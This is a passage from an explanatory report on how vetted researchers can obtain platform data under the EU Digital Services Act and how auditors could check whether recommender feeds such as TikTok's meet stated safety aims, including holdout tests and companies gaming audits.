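The last row describes a serious limit. Vetted researchers can request the results of tests a company has already run, but they can't require it to run new ones.

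### One application, step by step

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether TikTok's dispersion system really breaks up runs of sad videos. It asks for the viewing histories of 50,000 adults in the EU (an invented number) and the results from the control group that reportedly didn't receive TikTok's protections. The application would go through these steps:

1. **Eligibility.** Every applicant has to meet seven criteria, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out. Four concern the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The others concern the project, which must need the data it requests, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish its results free of charge.
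2. **Filing.** The team applies through an online portal to the Dutch digital services coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Dutch regulator gives only a preliminary opinion and the Irish one decides.
3. **Decision.** The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, but can extend this if it gives reasons.
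4. **Reasoned request.** If the regulator approves the application, it sends TikTok a formal demand that specifies the data, the dates and the method of access. It publishes a summary.
5. **Objection.** TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create serious security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to respond.
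6. **Mediation.** If TikTok still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.
7. **Access.** The team downloads the data or, for something as sensitive as viewing histories, probably analyses it in a secure environment that logs everything they do. TikTok has to explain what the data fields mean, and can't restrict standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request allows it.

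If everyone takes the maximum time allowed, the decision, objection and mediation take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. An extension or a court case would add more time. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide for platforms, advises that a company which thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal under Irish law as soon as the reasoned request arrives. The firm expects case law to develop quickly.

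### Applications, refusals and delays

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study whether hidden influencer marketing and live streams had boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to get through the API, and for non-public records of reshares outside the app, reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

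The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers worked full time at two universities but didn't prove it, because their documents weren't in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts. The regulator also wanted more information about their commercial independence, their security, their need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

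Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application to the standard of a research grant, and now advise treating it as a legal procedure that involves the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible for a large university, but many smaller ones won't have people with the time or expertise. The team also applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance, so later applicants may do better.

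Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that nobody had obtained data yet but the first approvals were under assessment. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, later put the total at 77.

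The approvals had still not come on 16 September, when Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, spoke at a conference in Hamburg. Regulators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a live account of her talk. Most applications therefore seem to have been stuck rather than refused, although nobody has published a full count of refusals.

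Part of the delay comes from so much of the work falling to Ireland. It is responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the DSA's strictest rules covered in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). They include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A team that wants to compare these five also has to apply separately for each.

Because no requests had been approved, the vetted route had produced no studies and given no researcher access to exposure logs, ranking weights or internal experiments. The Commission used its own powers to obtain internal documents and data for its investigation of TikTok. Article 40(3) requires platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems to regulators, but researchers have no equivalent right.

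### Enforcing access to public data

The Commission has so far enforced only the rules on access to public data. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that burdensome procedures at Meta and TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta disagreed and pointed to changes it had made to its tools. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

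The December 2025 decision against X went further, fining it €120 million for three violations, one of which was its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. X's terms banned researchers from scraping (collecting posts with their own software), and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. In July the Commission approved X's plan for ending its violations, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports.

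The fine is evidence that the Commission will act when a platform obstructs researchers. But it came more than two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, and after the elections that many researchers had wanted to study.

### Privacy

Platforms have reason to worry that sharing exposure logs would compromise users' privacy. When Netflix released customers' film ratings for a prediction contest, it replaced their names with numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that someone who knew eight of a customer's ratings and roughly when they were given could pick out that customer's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. A log of every video someone has watched contains far more detail and may reveal things the person has never mentioned online.

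On 17 September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines do not settle how researchers can handle such data, because they have no section on researchers' access. Commenters on the draft had pointed out the omission, and the EDPB (2026) promised to address the subject separately.

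The EDPB's draft advice on research in general, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), is more useful for now. The board accepts that genuine research can carry significant weight against people's privacy interests. It says researchers should use anonymous data where possible and otherwise replace names with codes, and that they may need further protection such as a secure environment.

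The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as data about health. A researcher generally needs a specific law that permits its use, or people's explicit consent. Another exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves. That could apply to a post about depression, but not to a record of who watched it. The team in the TikTok example could hardly get consent from 50,000 strangers, so it would have to find a suitable EU or national law. Whether one exists may depend on the country.

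TikTok's argument about conflicting laws is weaker for the vetted route. The delegated act states that a reasoned request creates a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a platform that complies has a legal basis for sharing the data. Researchers still need their own legal basis for using it.

### Trade secrets and security

A ranking formula is valuable to competitors and could help spammers. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify tighter conditions. For example, the regulator could let researchers run a ranking model in a secure environment and publish its effects on the feed but not its weights.

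Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive data may need new forms of peer review, since the access contract may prevent the research team from showing the data to anyone else. Other researchers would then have trouble checking the result.

X has published its weights, which makes it harder for other companies to argue that showing theirs to a few vetted academics would be ruinous, though Meta could reasonably reply that it has more to lose than X does.

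Platforms also say that researchers can't be trusted with the data. Their best example is Cambridge Analytica, because Aleksandr Kogan, who collected the data, was a Cambridge University academic. Bruns reports Weller's reply that the same platforms regularly sell such data to customers. This is a good objection to restrictions on public posts, which X sells through its API. It is a weaker objection to restrictions on exposure logs, which are much more private.

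Both problems are reasons to use secure environments, but researchers must be able to do their work in them. The delegated act requires these environments to have enough computing power for the project, which matters when a study processes millions of viewing records.

### What counts as data?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined ten company submissions on a draft of the delegated act, covering 15 of the 25 services, and the data catalogues that platforms must now publish. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that it shouldn't have to create data it didn't already have, for example by building new logging systems.

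Annabell worries mainly about scholars in the humanities and social sciences, who may need internal documents more than tables of numbers. Documents also matter for research on feeds. For example, a table could show that the weight on comments had doubled in March, but the reason might appear only in a memo. If memos don't count as data, researchers will keep depending on leaks like Frances Haugen's to learn why companies rank posts the way they do.

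Meta's position is partly fair, because a right to see existing records doesn't require a company to create new ones. But Meta's position also gives companies a reason not to record anything embarrassing. A platform that never measured how often its feed repeated sad videos could truthfully say it had no such data. Researchers could avoid this problem by requesting the logs of what users were shown and calculating the figure themselves.

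Meta's and Google's catalogues mostly link to datasets and APIs that already existed, while TikTok's consists of tables that favour numerical measures. Zalando, an online clothes shop, listed the widest range of data, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. Researchers may ask for data that isn't in a catalogue, but they first have to guess that it exists.

### The legal risk of scraping

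Researchers who can't get public data from a company can scrape it, at some legal risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used a browser extension to collect political advertisements. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a group that wins such a case has to pay for lawyers, which might deter university departments from scraping.

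American law protects scrapers only partly. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that scraping pages anyone can see probably doesn't violate the main federal law against hacking. But hiQ, the company that did the scraping in that case, later lost because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In the EU, the decision against X implies that a platform's terms can't stop eligible researchers from scraping public data to study systemic risks, but X's court challenge could change that.

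Researchers face dangers besides lawsuits. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Four of them ran organisations that work on online hate or disinformation.

### Plans in Britain and the United States

A British taskforce of researchers, set up by the public funding programme Smart Data Research UK, spent a year on the problem and was due to publish its final report on 9 September 2026. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, describes three routes that would develop at different speeds:

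- **Scraping** would first get clearer guidance from regulators, and later a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for research in the public interest.
- **Data donation** would move from one-off downloads towards a standard, continuous transfer from the user's account.
- **An independent intermediary**, established by law, would obtain data from platforms that researchers can't get in the other two ways.

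The intermediary matters most for studying feeds, because scraping can't show what the feed delivered to each person and data donation covers only people who volunteer. An intermediary could also meet the security requirements once, whereas the EU leaves every university to meet them separately. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets the government create a system of access for online safety research, but someone still has to decide who would run the intermediary, who would pay for it and how it would deal with the platforms.

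In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but it has not become law. Under earlier versions of the bill, the National Science Foundation would approve research projects, platforms would have to supply the data, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules. Those versions also included a legal safe harbour for researchers who scrape public data, provided they protect people's privacy.

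That combination would give American researchers something close to both EU routes, with stronger protection for scraping. It would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. A requirement to share viewing records might have a better chance in court, because it wouldn't make a company describe its own opinions.

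### Independence by permission

Without a legal right to data, researchers need the company's cooperation. In the 2020 election partnership with Meta, seventeen outside academics helped design experiments that changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting people, on phones as well as computers, and combined the results with Meta's records of what those people saw. No outside team has run anything comparable without a company's help. Meta didn't pay the academics, and they had the final say over what the papers concluded.

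Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy in a 2023 *Science* article, "Independence by permission", but didn't think the partnership should be a model for others. Meta's employees handled the raw data and understood the company's systems far better than the academics did. The academics couldn't ask about things they didn't know existed, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them. The project had also needed Meta's agreement, and Meta could decline to take part in another. Meta kept control of the ranking during the experiments too, as its emergency changes to the feed showed.

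Company data can also be wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had noticed that the dataset's figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Without that report, he could have used the faulty data for years without noticing the error.

The DSA wouldn't automatically prevent such an error, since the platform would still prepare the files. It requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, which guards against bias in their work but not against the company's mistakes or omissions. A vetted team could check for these with recordings from its own panel. For example, if 500 panel members let the company identify their accounts, the team could compare the posts recorded on their screens with those in the company's exposure logs.

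Even accurate logs can't replace an experiment, so the most valuable data to request may be the results of a long holdout test a company has already run, such as Facebook's test of its clickbait terms or the one TikTok reportedly ran on its protections. Such tests cover phone use and last longer than any outside team could manage. The companies probably measured use far more carefully than well-being, so researchers would have to rely on indirect signs of harm, such as how often people opened the app at three in the morning.

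## How could an auditor check that a feed serves its stated values?

TikTok hasn't published a limit on how often its feed may repeat dieting videos, so an auditor couldn't fail the feed for repeating them too often, even with every exposure log the company keeps. Isola points out that in its 2025 risk report, TikTok wrote only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". To turn an aim like this into a commitment the company can be held to, someone has to settle six things: the value the feed should serve, an observable outcome, a comparison group, a threshold, someone independent of the company to measure the outcome, and a consequence for missing the threshold.

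### One promise, from definition to verdict

Take the aim of showing minors fewer long runs of body-image videos. With invented numbers, the six parts might look like this:

| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Value | Minors shouldn't get one video about bodies or dieting after another |
| Outcome | The share of minors who get a long run in a given week, meaning at least 5 body-image videos among any 20 in a row |
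| Comparison group | Minors, chosen by lot, who get the new ranking four weeks after everyone else |
| Threshold | The new ranking must cut that share by at least half |
| Measurer | An auditor appointed by the regulator, working from the company's exposure logs |
| Consequence | A fine, and a non-personalised feed for minors until the company passes |

The second half of the consequence adapts an idea from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, which would require a non-personalised default for minors wherever a platform knows too little about what benefits them in the long term.

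The auditor needs to take the most care in defining the outcome. Counting any 5 videos in 20, rather than 5 in a row, stops the company from avoiding the count by breaking up runs with an occasional cooking video. The auditor also has to decide who counts as a minor. TikTok's report counts users with a declared age of 13 to 17, so it would miss a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult. But according to documents from American lawsuits, TikTok also predicts users' ages, so the auditor could include accounts that TikTok predicts belong to minors.

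Somebody then has to label the videos. If software recognises 80% of body-image videos and its mistakes are unrelated, it will detect only 33% of the runs that contain exactly five, but 94% of those that contain eight. The auditor needs labels from people, or from a model that played no part in building the feed, because a company can break up only the runs its classifier recognises, and checking the result with the same classifier will find almost none left.

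Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 minors from each group, and in one week 600 of the comparison group get a long run, compared with 270 of those with the new ranking. The estimated fall is 55%, above the 50% needed to pass, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 61%, so the true fall could be less than half. The company therefore fails if it has to prove success but passes if the regulator has to prove failure. With 40,000 minors in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to 52–58% and the company passes under either rule. This gives the company a reason to hand over more data if it has to prove success, and less if the regulator has to prove failure.

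Even if the feed clearly passed the audit, that wouldn't show that teenagers felt any better about their bodies. The auditor could survey them, but would need thousands of responses to detect an effect as small as those in the field experiments.

### What auditors test, and who pays them

The DSA already requires something that sounds similar. Under Article 37, an independent firm audits each year whether the largest platforms have met their duties, including the duty to assess systemic risks. The platforms choose and pay that firm. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

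*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard whose methods come from financial auditing: reading documents and samples of code, interviewing managers, watching staff carry out a procedure, asking third parties for confirmation, or repeating a procedure themselves. These methods work for financial records because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a feed behaves differently for each user and changes as people use it.

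An auditor can also confirm that a feature exists without noticing that it misleads people. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They propose that auditors simulate users and record what the feed delivers.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in 23 reports from late 2025. KPMG is one of the auditors.

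| Duty | Negative opinions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking parameters (Article 27) | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35(1)) | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly about decisions on content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 43% | 19% |

Auditors are therefore willing to give their clients negative opinions, but rarely over ranking. A year earlier, 13–25% of opinions on Articles 27 and 38 were negative, depending on the part. Companies may well have improved their descriptions since then, because descriptions are easy to fix. But KPMG also found that many platforms still explain too little about how they weigh the parameters.

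For Articles 34 and 35, Albert found that the first auditors mostly checked paperwork, such as whether a company had documented its process and linked each risk to a safeguard. An industry group had also advised auditors to withhold an opinion, in many cases, on duties the European Commission was already investigating. That left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without a conclusion on the two articles in the first round. AliExpress's auditor gave no judgment on the duties for which the Commission later fined the online marketplace €550 million. *DSA tracker #10*, by datalawgy, reports that the fine was partly for inadequately assessing how its recommender and advertising systems spread illegal products.

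X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry's advice and gave X negative opinions on assessing and reducing risks. X declined to act on these findings and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it to protect auditors' independence, but those rules don't let a company use the change to escape criticism. FTI did not lose every client it criticised, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it has now rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year. Some of the 2026 documents were still unpublished on 1 December, so a full count for this year isn't possible yet.

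There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, with factories that normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as compliant, and the factories went on to pollute less. Europe already has a way to collect money for a similar fund. The largest platforms pay a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, according to *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026). For a company with a net income of €50 billion, that is up to €25 million a year, though the fee already has to cover the European Commission's own work.

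### What TikTok reports and what it knows

TikTok's risk assessment supplies many numbers, but not the ones an auditor needs. Isola criticised the assessment's single broad rating and its use of removal figures, and found little information on how often people get similar videos one after another or whether the videos become more extreme.

TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU were filtering out hashtags or keywords in March 2025, fewer than 2% of its more than 150 million users there. Even if everyone used the filter, it might achieve nothing, because someone who blocks "diet" can still get "what I eat in a day". The 2026 report has similar gaps. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three years of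 companies' risk assessments and concluded that the assessments, in their current form, are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability (EDRi, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, 2026).

TikTok sometimes measures the effects of its own features. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the European reports with internal documents from American lawsuits. One undated TikTok study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos urging them to take a break. In TikTok's A/B tests, its screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

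Those tests had an observable outcome, a comparison group and a threshold, but the threshold limited how well the tools could work. TikTok's leaders would accept a fall of no more than 5% in the time people spent on the app. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent over four hours a day on it, and a 5% cut to four hours is only about 12 minutes. Chapman and Steinberg caution that these documents mostly support the plaintiffs' case, that some are several years old, and that they reveal little about the recommender system itself. But the documents do show that TikTok can measure whether a safeguard works, and regulators could require the company to include the results in its risk assessment.

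### Keeping some users on last year's feed

Short A/B tests miss slow effects, as Facebook's two-year test of its clickbait terms showed. They also miss individually tiny effects. Suppose a platform changes its ranking a hundred times a year, and each change lowers satisfaction by 0.002 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, a test would need about 3.9 million survey answers per group to detect one such change, so the platform would probably launch all hundred. If the effects add up, satisfaction falls by 0.2 standard deviations over the year, which a test could detect by comparing 393 people who got all the changes with 393 who got none.

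*Better Feeds* proposes making this comparison mandatory. Each year, a platform would choose a new holdout group and leave that group's design unchanged for at least 12 months. The group would resemble the whole user base, but with extra minors and extra people from the 1% who use the platform most, so that the platform could study them separately. The platform would track how many people in each group were still active after one, six and 12 months, survey them about their experiences, and measure broader harms or benefits, such as effects on well-being. It would publish the combined results, and an outside auditor would check them. Companies could keep the individual design changes secret, which makes this easier for them to accept than publishing a formula.

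A yearly holdout shows whether a feed got better or worse during the year, but not whether it is good. A platform with a terrible feed could report steady improvement for a long time. The result also doesn't show which of the hundred changes caused it.

Companies could also cheat. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that a platform might neglect the holdout group's software, for example by not retraining its prediction models. The old feed would get worse, making the new one look better. The auditor therefore needs to inspect both systems and check that their models get the same upkeep.

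### Who can go without a safeguard?

A protection that a platform announces may not reach every user. TikTok withheld its protections against repetitive content from a holdout group of about 10% of its US users, or roughly 15 million people, according to a sealed court document described by Fortune (2026). In a letter quoted by Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children*, two US senators wrote that TikTok had announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid clusters of similar videos, but had not disclosed that it was withholding the protection from anyone. One of the company's stated reasons for the holdout was to measure the effect on daily active users and "core metrics", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*. TikTok says it is committed to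 user safety.

After the death of Chase Nasca, the 16-year-old in the holdout group, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, according to the senators' letter. TikTok could therefore have measured this kind of exposure for everyone in the group during the test.

TikTok also didn't need such a large holdout group. When nearly everyone else gets the change, a test with a holdout group of 15 million people can detect an effect of less than 0.001 standard deviations, and one with 150,000 can still detect an effect of 0.007. In March 2023, TikTok's internal review recommended shrinking the group to below 1% of users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026).

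For rare and serious harm, however, a small group isn't enough. Suppose one user in 10,000 would come to serious harm in a year, and a safeguard would prevent a fifth of these cases. A company would need about two million people in the holdout group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. About 200 of them would come to harm, including about 40 whom the safeguard would have protected, and few people would consider this an acceptable way to learn that it works.

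*Better Feeds* deals with this by exempting changes that aim specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm without increasing engagement or revenue, so holdout users would get them along with everyone else. That seems right for protections against self-harm content, but a safeguard that was also meant to keep people on the platform might not qualify, and the company could then withhold it from holdout users. The company would also be the first to decide what counts as a safety change, so the auditor should review those decisions.

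Exempting safeguards makes it harder to find out whether they work. There are at least three ways around this:

- **Calculate the other feed without showing it.** When a teenager refreshes the app, the platform ranks the videos with and without the safeguard, shows the safer list and logs both. The auditor can compare the number of long runs, and nobody has to go without protection. But this works best for a single refresh, because the unprotected feed would also have learned from how the teenager reacted to it.
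- **Stagger the launch.** If engineers can't protect everyone on the same day anyway, a lottery can decide who goes first. The four-week delay in the body-image example is defensible on these grounds, but not if the company could have launched for everyone at once.
- **Compare two safeguards.** Everyone gets some protection, and the auditor learns which version works better.

For ordinary changes, such as a new weight on comments, a year-long holdout is much easier to defend, because nobody knows in advance which group will be better off. The company should still disclose that it keeps a holdout group and let people leave it. Medical trials have independent committees that can stop a trial early if one group is doing much worse, and a long holdout should have one too.

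### Companies that study for the test

Once a company knows the test, it can aim to pass the test rather than serve the value behind it. In the body-image example, it could space out four such videos in every 20 to stay just below the limit, or replace dieting videos with ones about loneliness. Even a published weight can mislead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that a platform that starts measuring viewing time in seconds instead of minutes can report a sixtieth of the old weight without changing the ranking.

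The Commission has avoided this by keeping its test methods secret, but that means other platforms can't tell what standard they have to meet and outsiders can't look for mistakes in the method. The public also has to trust that investigators didn't choose the measure after seeing the results. As a compromise, the auditor could lodge a sealed description of the measure with a court before using it and publish the description with the verdict, much as researchers preregister a study.

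*Rotating measures* would allow even more openness. An auditor could publish a list of 20 measures and draw five at random at the end of each year. A company that met only ten of the 20 would have a 1.6% chance of passing all five. One that met 18 would have a 55% chance, so it would be caught slightly less than half the time. If neglecting the other two measures saved it €50 million a year (an invented figure), the fine would have to exceed about €112 million to make neglect unprofitable. Results from different years would be hard to compare, though, so a few measures should stay the same.

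*Random inspection* prevents a company from behaving well only during the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and cut their emissions while the tests ran. A platform could similarly detect suspected test accounts and show them a better feed. If the auditor instead checks real users' logs from randomly chosen past days, the company can improve the result only by falsifying its records, which is riskier than adjusting a ranking.

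Measuring several outcomes makes it harder for a company to replace one harm with another. The auditor could count runs of videos about sadness and loneliness as well as body image, and also measure the total share of such videos and use of the app after midnight. But with more tests, a company that met all five standards would be more likely to fail one by bad luck. If each test wrongly fails it 5% of the time and the errors are unrelated, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Averaging the outcomes would reduce that problem, but it would let a company offset a bad result on body image with an easy success elsewhere. Requiring stronger evidence before failing a company on any single outcome is probably better.

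*Outside replication* is the best protection against false records, and it exposed Volkswagen's deception. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and found far higher emissions than in the laboratory. For feeds, the equivalents are test accounts, surveys and recordings from panels. Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used paired minor and adult accounts to audit advertising on TikTok. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online, which requires no data from the platforms.

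These checks are much less precise than a company's logs. If 3% of minors get a long run of body-image videos in a given week, a panel of 500 would include about 15 of them, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. That is enough to cast doubt on a company's reported figure of 1%, but not on a figure of 2%. Following the same panel for several months would narrow the margin, but researchers would first need 500 teenagers, and in most cases their parents, to agree to have everything on the teenagers' feeds recorded.
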